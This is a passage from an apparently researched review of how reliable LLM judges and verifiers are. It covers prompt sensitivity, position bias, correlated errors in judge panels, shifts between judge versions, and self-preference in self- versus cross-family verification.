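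An agreement rate of 92% is probably good enough for the study's main conclusion. The median model mirrored the user on 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and on 79% when the user argued. A topic counts as mirroring only if the chatbot agrees with the claim when the user supports it and disagrees with the claim when the user opposes it. Random changes to the labels would break this pattern more often than create it, so they would tend to shrink the gap between 50% and 79%.

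### One sentence removed from a scoring prompt

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts which of ten judge models will be most reliable for each item and combines the scores of those it selects. To test the system's sensitivity to the prompt, they used two prompts to score the completeness of summaries from 1 to 5. The second prompt omitted the list of valid scores, which is a single sentence in the printed template and follows an instruction that already gives the range.

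This small edit changed about 30% of the scores by one point. Li, Wang and colleagues still describe the system as highly robust, mainly because agreement with human scores seemed to hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro either matched the human score under both prompts or missed it under both on 439 of 495 items (88.7%), and matched it under only one prompt on the other 56.

This way of counting misses many of the changes. Suppose a person gives a summary 2 and the judge gives it 4 under one prompt and 5 under the other. The judge's error has grown, but the item counts as stable because neither score matches the person's. If a match means exactly the same score, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores changed as often as the average, about 149 of its 495 scores changed. Only 56 of those matched the human score under one prompt but not the other, and the remaining 93 or so were wrong under both.

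The 88.7% also does not show that the overall rate of agreement stayed the same. The rate would be identical under both prompts if 28 of the 56 items gained a match and 28 lost one, but it would have fallen by 11 points if all 56 lost one. The paper does not give the split.

The choice of jurors looks steadier. Of the four jurors chosen for each item, an average of 3.5 were the same under both prompts, compared with 1.6 expected from random selection. All four stayed the same for 58% of items. However, the team retrained the part of the system that predicts reliability on the scores from the second prompt. The check therefore shows that repeating the whole procedure with a slightly different prompt gives similar juries. It does not test the more common situation, in which someone edits the prompt of a system already in use.

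### What a correlation leaves out

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* describes a method for training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The method uses GPT-4o as a judge to score the harmfulness of each answer's final response, its reasoning, and the two together, from 0 to 1. The team paraphrased the scoring prompt, for example by changing "safety classifier" to "automated safety assessor", and calculated the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores. It was 0.91 for the final response, 0.58 for the reasoning and 0.67 for the two together. The paper presents these results as evidence of consistent behaviour.

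The Pearson correlation between scores x and y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Only distances from the average enter the formula. If a new wording adds one point to every score, the average also rises by one, every distance stays the same, and r is exactly 1. An example with ten answers on a five-point scale shows what this can conceal:

| | Wording A | Wording B |
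|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Average | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Share scoring 4 or more | 30% | 70% |

The correlation is 1, and so is any measure that depends only on the order of the answers. But every answer's score changes, and with a pass mark of 4 the pass rate more than doubles. Something similar may happen with real prompts. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) describes the effect of a prompt's tone as a shift in the judge's severity.

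*Alignment-Weighted DPO* trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt whose full scores differ by more than 0.5. A uniform shift in scores would do little damage, because adding a constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Compression would do much more. If the paraphrase halved every score, the correlation would still be 1, but no two scores could differ by more than 0.5, so the method would have no pairs to train on.

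The reported correlations are also well below 1, which a uniform shift or halving of the scores cannot explain. The full score, which selects the training pairs, had a correlation of 0.67. Squaring this gives 0.44, so a linear relationship with the old scores accounts for less than half of the variation in the new ones. The corresponding figure for the reasoning score is 0.33.

Even so, these low correlations do not prove that the judge is unstable. If nearly all the answers were harmless and scored close to 0, a few disagreements could lower the correlation while most scores barely moved. The paper gives neither the number of answers nor the spread of their scores, and it has no repeat baseline. The prompt also asks for a true-or-false verdict on whether each answer is harmful. The share of those verdicts that changed would have been more informative, and easy to report and interpret.

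### When a stable average is enough

Many users of judges need only an average. A team comparing a new chatbot with the old one can ignore changes in individual verdicts if they cancel out. Suppose rewording flips 8% of yes-or-no verdicts, and each flip is equally likely to go either way. With 300 items, 24 verdicts flip, and the net change is typically about √24, or 5 verdicts, which moves the share of yes verdicts by 1.6 percentage points. With 3,000 items, the share typically moves by about 0.5 points. If all the flips go the same way, it moves by 8 points however many items there are.

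A team can therefore rely on a stable average only after checking whether the changes go mostly in one direction. A one-way shift matters most when the team compares its result with a published rate from another prompt, since Zhang found that equivalent wordings can change a harmful-response rate by more than 20 points.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tests whether an added prompt makes medical chatbots less likely to give unsafe, overconfident answers. The paper changed the judge model, not the wording. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, 1,147 of 3,534 answers went from unsafe to safe, and only 15 went the other way. Both judges still found that the added prompt reduced unsafe answers, by 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 13.1 with Claude Sonnet 5. But a hospital choosing between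 chatbots might reach a different decision depending on the judge, because the change of judge lowered the unsafe rate by 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by less than 5 for Grok 4.3.

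## Replacing the judge with another model

Yang and colleagues tested whether replacing a judge with a larger or newer model makes its verdicts more accurate and less biased. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and, separately, four successive releases from the developer MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). They used GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, from two other developers, as reference judges.

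The judges evaluated answers from four datasets with human labels. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead a judge, PandaLM has 894 pairs on general instructions, and a sample from Chatbot Arena has 1,997 pairs that users had voted on. Judge's Verdict has 200 technical-support answers, which the judges labelled on a three-level scale.

### Larger sizes and newer releases

The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label:

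| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Making the judge nineteen times larger greatly improved its accuracy on LLMBar but did not improve it on PandaLM. Yang and colleagues ran 18 significance tests, comparing each model with the next on the three pairwise datasets. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B made a significant difference, on both LLMBar (where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points from the release before it.

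These tests can miss a gradual improvement. Qwen3 gained another 6.1 points on LLMBar between 4B and 32B, but Yang and colleagues tested that gain only in two smaller steps. The MiniMax results likewise show only that any gains were small. MiniMax trained the series mainly for work as agents, so there was no particular reason to expect better judging.

No judge was best on every dataset, so a judge chosen on one kind of item may be the wrong choice for another. Norman and colleagues found the same with 21 judges on three benchmarks. Eleven judges moved at least four places in the ranking between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top three on all three.

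### Position bias in older and newer judges

More accurate judges were also less affected by the order of the answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers in each LLMBar pair, Qwen3 1.7B changed its choice on 32.0% of pairs and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, changed its choice most often of the MiniMax models, but the three-point gap between it and the lowest is only about 13 pairs and could be chance.

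Across the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because each pair has one right answer and a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that is right 90% of the time over both orders can therefore flip on at most 20% of pairs.

A flip is also a sign that the verdict is unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared answers from JudgeBench. When the verdict stayed the same after the swap, the original verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time. When it flipped, the original verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

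The best evidence on recent models comes from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They gave seven judges pairs of answers to 439 questions, swapped the answers, and also sent the original prompts twice. Subtracting the changes that occurred on repetition leaves the effect of position:

- **GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o**, the two older judges, changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100.
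- **Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash**, all from 2026, changed at most 6.

Other biases have not faded. The 2026 judges reacted at least as strongly as the older ones when an answer had an emotional tone or an invented citation, though penalising an invented citation may be sound judgement, and the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalised it, even when the padded answer was the better one. Replacing the old judge with a newer one could therefore turn a wordy chatbot's advantage into a disadvantage.

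Position still matters a great deal for some judges and tasks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* swapped the order of the summaries in 1,200 pairs for each of four judges, which could not declare a tie. GPT-OSS-120B reversed its choice on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 53%. Two summaries of the same text are often about equally good, so their order can more easily affect the choice.

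Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals on 55.4% of pairs with judges from four older families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). The rate for Gemma 2 was 78.8%. Random noise cannot produce rates this high, because if a judge prefers an answer with probability p regardless of order, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

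Judges from the same model family can differ widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's preference for the first answer departed from an even split. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judging every pair in both orders is worthwhile even with a strong judge.

### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

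Instead of choosing one model, a team can take the majority verdict of several. *Replacing Judges with Juries* argued for such panels in 2024. The idea rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority is right more often than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently. If three judges erred independently and were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 78% of the time.

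Judges do not err independently, because some items mislead most of them. Yang and colleagues describe this with a beta-binomial model. Each item has its own probability q that a vote on it is correct, and q varies between items according to

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single vote and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. If ρ is near 0, q is close to p on every item. If ρ is near 1, q is close to 0 or 1 on most items, so the votes on each of those items are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

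Take p = 0.70 and ρ = 0.7. Then s is 0.429, and the two parameters of the distribution are 0.3 and 0.129. A majority of three is correct with probability 3E[q²] − 2E[q³], where E is the average over items:

- E[q²] = p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.49 + 0.147 = 0.637
- E[q³] = 0.637 × (0.3 + 2) / (0.429 + 2) = 0.603
- 3 × 0.637 − 2 × 0.603 = 0.70

The panel gains less than half a percentage point over one judge. The full distribution of votes shows why:

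| Correct votes out of three | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Majority correct | 78.4% | 70.4% |

A majority vote can correct a mistake only when one judge is wrong and two are right. That happens on 44% of items if errors are independent, but on 10% if they are correlated. The table also shows that correlated errors make a unanimous verdict less reliable. All three judges are wrong on a fifth of the items when errors are correlated, compared with fewer than 3% when they are independent.

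An error correlation of 0.7 is realistic. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and combined the samples by vote. On LLMBar, the error correlation was 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges and 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. With the beta-binomial model, they were off by only 0.8 and 0.4 points, but the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes they then predicted, which makes the close fit less impressive. Panels of different models also performed worse than they would have with independent errors, so mixing model families did not remove the problem.

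### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem in mixed panels. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items came from the MNLI dataset, and the majority label of 100 people counted as the right answer.

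The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. (In the example above, three votes with a correlation of 0.7 count as 1.25.)

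Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Rewording the prompt on MNLI left the number of effective votes at 2.17. Judges from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items.

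Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the judges applied the label "contradiction" more readily than the crowd did, perhaps because they read the word more broadly. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors. Ten human labels per item, analysed in the same way, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

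Comparing the panel with the best judge also overstates how well a single judge would do in practice, because nobody can identify the best one without labelled items. Based on Kohli's error rates, the average judge's accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. A panel is a reasonable choice for a team that has no labels, though finding the strongest judge may work better if the team has a few hundred labelled items.

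A panel can also be more accurate than every one of its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models from seven families check product data from an online shop, each with three prompts. The 21 configurations carried only about 2.6 effective votes, yet their majority was more accurate than any one of them. The study's design partly favours the majority, because the team accepted most labels without review when the majority agreed with them. An expert who audited 400 of these labels overturned 3%.

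At equal cost, Scarinci and colleagues got higher accuracy from mixing models than from mixing prompts. Three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, and one family with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. Subasic and colleagues had reported that combining wordings gives more consistent results than combining models. These findings can both be true because different models disagree more, which lowers consistency, but a panel can correct errors only if its members disagree.

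Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, partly because judges favour answers from their own family.

### Whether explicit reasoning makes a judge more robust

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning on and off. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. Turning reasoning on raised the largest model's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 60.1% to 78.8% and used less than twice the computation. That model has 4 billion parameters.

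They also tested how consistent the 4B model's verdicts were when something irrelevant changed:

| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Note that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Note naming an answer's source, such as ChatGPT | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Note giving an assistant a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
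| Worse answer padded | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning helped on average in every row, but it may only have reduced random variation, since Jayarao and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7 and did not measure repeat agreement. They tested these biases on one small model. They also did not paraphrase the judge prompt, so the results cannot show whether reasoning makes a verdict less sensitive to rewording.

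Reasoning did not always raise scores the most. On safety questions, the 4B model scored 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety questions even when it reasoned.

Other studies support this. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent when prompted to give a verdict without an explanation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to several biases than models without reasoning, although length and position still affected judges in general. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three reasoning judges would each favour one position by less than 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

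A low position bias does not seem to require long reasoning. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 models and found small position effects in all of them, although three ran with hidden reasoning switched off and wrote only a short explanation before the verdict.

Step-by-step reasoning can make a panel of judges less accurate. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason this way, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

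### What a moved score means after an upgrade

Suppose a team upgrades its judge and the scores rise. If the judged answers are the same, the target model has not changed, and the new scores show only that the new judge measures differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what can differ. They had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals, and found a different kind of change in each:

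- **The whole scale moved.** Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Adjusting the new scores can largely correct the average, though not the scores of individual proposals.
- **The order changed.** Gemma 4 was only slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on average. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment can reconcile the two. The team has to score old items again.
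- **The scores stopped distinguishing.** Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, but its scores were almost useless.

An average would have hidden the last two changes. The shift in Gemma's scores may be an improvement, because the new version separated sound proposals from deliberately chosen flawed ones much better than the old one.

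In the Mistral case, the effect of rewording the prompt also depended on the model version. An equivalent paraphrase raised the spread of the new version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 but hardly affected the old version's scores. A prompt that proved robust with one judge therefore needs testing again with its successor.

Moving to a newer version of the judge also shifted scores in essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer judges. The two judges in each pair differed in strictness, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that changed judges between two years could mistake such a shift for a real change in its pupils' writing. Adjusting the scores against essays with human marks reduced the false change from 133 points to 0.1, but did not remove disagreements about individual essays.

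A judge can also change without anyone choosing to replace it. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge labelled the same 150 answers on two consecutive days. On the second day it withdrew 24 of the 75 labels in one category and added none. The likely cause was an automatic update to the software that sent the prompts, which had begun to insert about 520 extra tokens (pieces of text) before each one. The model itself may have stayed the same.

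If the target model changes along with the judge, the two effects mix. An invented example shows how to separate them:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot's answers | 70% | 75% |
| New chatbot's answers | 72% | 76% |

When either judge scores both chatbots, the new one leads by only one or two points, although a report that compares last year's 70% with this year's 76% suggests a gain of six. For a fair comparison, the team needs the old chatbot's saved answers but not the old judge, which the provider may have withdrawn, because the new judge can score both sets of answers. A one-point lead may still be noise, so the team should also run the new judge twice on the same answers.

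The new judge may be right to give the old answers 75%, or it may just be more lenient. The team can tell which judge is more accurate only by checking both against trustworthy labels on items of the same kind as those it wants to judge.

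## Verifiers checking solutions from their own and other model families

Researchers can measure which models are best at checking another model's work by comparing their verdicts with known answers. A model may be good at checking its own answer, or it may repeat the mistake it made when solving the problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checking by models from the same family and from other families in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*

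The study used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 are post-trained models, which their developers trained further to follow instructions or reason, and 16 are base models, which have mostly just learned to predict text. Most of the results cover the post-trained models.

Each model acted as a *solver* on nine benchmarks. Six are existing question sets: GSM8K and AIME (mathematics), CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science) and two parts of MMLU (STEM subjects and social sciences). The other three are sets of 1,000 generated puzzles: Sudoku, multiplication of 4×4 matrices, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The verifiers then labelled the solutions correct or incorrect, in three pairings:

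- **Self-verification:** a model checks its own solutions.
- **Same-family verification:** it checks solutions from other models in its family.
- **Cross-family verification:** it checks solutions from models in other families.

The four post-trained families are Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and the last three are related. Alibaba made both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on output from its R1 model. The study also counts base and post-trained versions as different families. In its smaller experiments with 12 models, half of the 108 cross-family pairs join two models descended from Qwen. If related models miss the same errors, an unrelated verifier may have a larger advantage than the study suggests.

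### How verifier gain works

Two rates describe a verifier. The *true positive rate* (T) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and the *false positive rate* (F) is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. If the solver is right with probability p, the accuracy of the accepted solutions is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

*Verifier gain* is this accuracy minus p.

If 60 of a solver's 100 solutions are correct, a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.90 accepts 54 of those 60. If its false positive rate is 0.30, it also accepts 12 of the 40 incorrect solutions, so the accuracy among accepted solutions is 54/66, or 0.82, a gain of 0.22 over the solver's 0.60. If the false positive rate is 0.60 instead, the verifier accepts 24 incorrect solutions, and the accuracy falls to 0.69, a gain of only 0.09.

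Gain also depends on the solver, even when the verifier's two rates stay the same:

| Solver accuracy | Gain if F = 0.30 | Gain if F = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier can raise its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Verifier accuracy doesn't reflect this limit, because a verifier that accepts every solution from such a solver is also right 90% of the time but doesn't improve the results.

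Lu and colleagues use gain to predict the benefit of *rejection sampling*, in which the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. The prediction is exact only if all the problems are equally hard. Suppose a solver always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and 10% of incorrect ones. On first attempts, 50 of every 55 accepted solutions are correct, for a gain of 0.41. But the solver keeps producing wrong solutions to the hard half until the verifier accepts one, so the system's final accuracy is still 50%. The 0.41 is a fair measure if the system may leave rejected problems unanswered, but gain can greatly overstate the benefit if the system must answer every problem.

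To check the prediction, the team ran rejection sampling with the three smallest models from each post-trained family. They allowed up to nine attempts and kept the last one if the verifier accepted none. The measured improvements were noisy, but self-verification again helped less than either of the other pairings.

### Gains by pairing, task and training

Averaged over the nine benchmarks, models gained least from self-verification, slightly more from same-family verification and most from cross-family verification. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. Qwen2.5 and Llama3 improved somewhat, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the stronger solvers, hardly improved. Stronger solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept incorrect solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

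Training a model to reason widened the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification. Post-training raised average solver accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also raised the false positive rate in self-verification and reduced the gain from self-verification. Gains from cross-family verification grew, especially for Qwen3.

Part of the fall in self-verification gain follows arithmetically from the solver's higher accuracy. If post-training raises that accuracy from 0.40 to 0.75 and the verifier's true and false positive rates stay at 0.90 and 0.30, the gain falls from 0.27 to 0.15. This happens in self-verification because post-training changes the solver along with the verifier, whereas in cross-family verification the set of solvers stays the same. The arithmetic cannot explain the higher false positive rate, however.

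Gains were also larger on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on matrix multiplication, CSQA, GPQA and MMLU. A completed Sudoku is easy to check against the rules, while checking a recalled fact requires much the same knowledge as answering the question. AIME did not fit the general trend, possibly because some models had seen similar problems in training.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same problems, including multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. So even if a task is easier to check than to solve in principle, a language model may not check it well.

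### Why a model may miss its own mistakes

Lu and colleagues propose that verifiers tend to accept errors that resemble their own. To test this, they converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were on average. The more similar the solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted the solver's incorrect ones. In cross-family pairs, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller gain. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, showed a similar pattern.

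A rival explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their work. Qwen3 and DeepSeek did so without prompting 73% to 96% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for the weaker families. If a solver has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, a second check by the same model finds few of the rest. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek also differ from the weaker families in ability and training, so the contrast does not show that self-checking is the cause. Comparing the same solver with its reasoning switched on and off would be a better test.

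Verifiers also tend to accept more incorrect solutions when the solver is stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o check one another on mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They compared solvers on problems where every solver had made at least one error. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the incorrect solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, including those from other developers, so the resemblance between the two Qwen models is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

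The weaker solvers made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. In the case studies, stronger solvers tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot. They did this even though Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3 in its non-thinking mode, which suggests that solvers can make errors that verifiers miss without long self-checking.

This makes the pairings harder to compare. When a strong Qwen3 model checks its own solutions, the errors come from a strong solver, but many of the errors it checks from other families come from weaker solvers. Those errors are easier to detect and leave more room for gain, so a cross-family advantage could appear even if the verifier treated all families alike.

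The problems also differ, because a verifier's own errors are all on problems it got wrong, while many of another model's errors are on problems the verifier can solve. A verifier that works out the answer itself will catch the other model's errors more easily, even if it does not favour its own work. The false positive rates for the three pairings do not adjust for this difference. The similarity analysis may have the same weakness, since two strong models will often write similar solutions just because both are right.

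### Separating favouritism from quality

Research on *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, has dealt with the same difficulty, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of an answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with known answers and finds that much of strong models' self-preference is justified. Harmful self-preference, where the judge chooses its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge could not answer well.

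A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may still be guessing because it cannot solve the problem, rather than favouring itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong and a reference answer was right, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

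The table shows the results for five judges on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU:

| Judge | MATH500: own wrong answer | MATH500: another model's | MMLU: own wrong answer | MMLU: another model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1% | 49.6% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 62.0% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | 35.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | 65.4% | 42.1% |
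| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 41.3% | 43.2% | 42.3% |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference across all experiments to judges' uncertainty on questions they got wrong, but this figure varies widely between models. On MATH500, accounting for this uncertainty reduced measured self-preference by 98.8% on average. However, judges that favoured the other model's wrong answer count as reductions of more than 100%, which offsets judges with real self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points, though on only 20 problems. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges showed significant self-preference, including all five Qwen2.5 models.

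The control also weakens the claim in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that longer reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. With the control, reasoning helped some judges but made self-preference worse in several Qwen models.

No one seems to have applied this control to the three verification pairings. It would compare how often a verifier accepts its own wrong solutions with how often it accepts another model's wrong solutions to the same problems. If the two rates were equal, the low gains from self-verification would be due to the difficulty of the problems, and another verifier would help only if it could solve them.

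### Preference for related models

Judges can also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers from four families and showed that studies can easily mismeasure this preference. A common method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (a difference of 0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), but the scores mostly reflected how good each family's answers were.

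They corrected for quality by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge:

| Family of the answers | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers slightly less than half of its support, but this still shows a preference for them because the other judges gave them even less. The average preference was 6.7 percentage points. It did not shrink when the team adjusted for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs, although the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48).

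Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, per token, as text from other families, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This fits the idea that verifiers accept solutions resembling their own but does not prove it, because some other quality of the text could make it both more predictable and more highly rated. The study also did not include mathematics or programming, where solutions can be checked for correctness.

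Two other studies measured preference while adjusting for quality:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than quality justified. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.
- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with the ranking that outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the answers themselves.

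### Changing the verifier while keeping the solver

Someone building a system usually already has a solver and wants to know which verifier to add. The relevant comparison therefore keeps the solver and its solutions fixed and changes the verifier. Lu and colleagues grouped their results by verifier and averaged over solvers, so their averages don't directly show which verifier works best with a particular solver.

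*RubricRefine* (2026) directly compared a model verifying its own work with a verifier from another family, for one pair of models. GPT-4.1 carried out tasks using software tools, and a verifier scored its plans and prompted repairs. The success rate was 0.852 when GPT-4.1 was also the verifier and 0.861 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Claude had only three trials, so the success rate with Claude as verifier could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 percentage points lower to 5 points higher than with GPT-4.1. This is a reason not to assume a large benefit from every unrelated verifier, though it does not show that the choice of family is irrelevant.

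The evidence in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to outside models. On all seven benchmarks, a consensus of models from other families selected better solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts than DeepSeek-V3.2 did by checking them itself. However, the consensus combined several models and the self-check used only one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra votes, although correlated errors limit how much a panel can add.

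### Whether the cross-family advantage survives rewording

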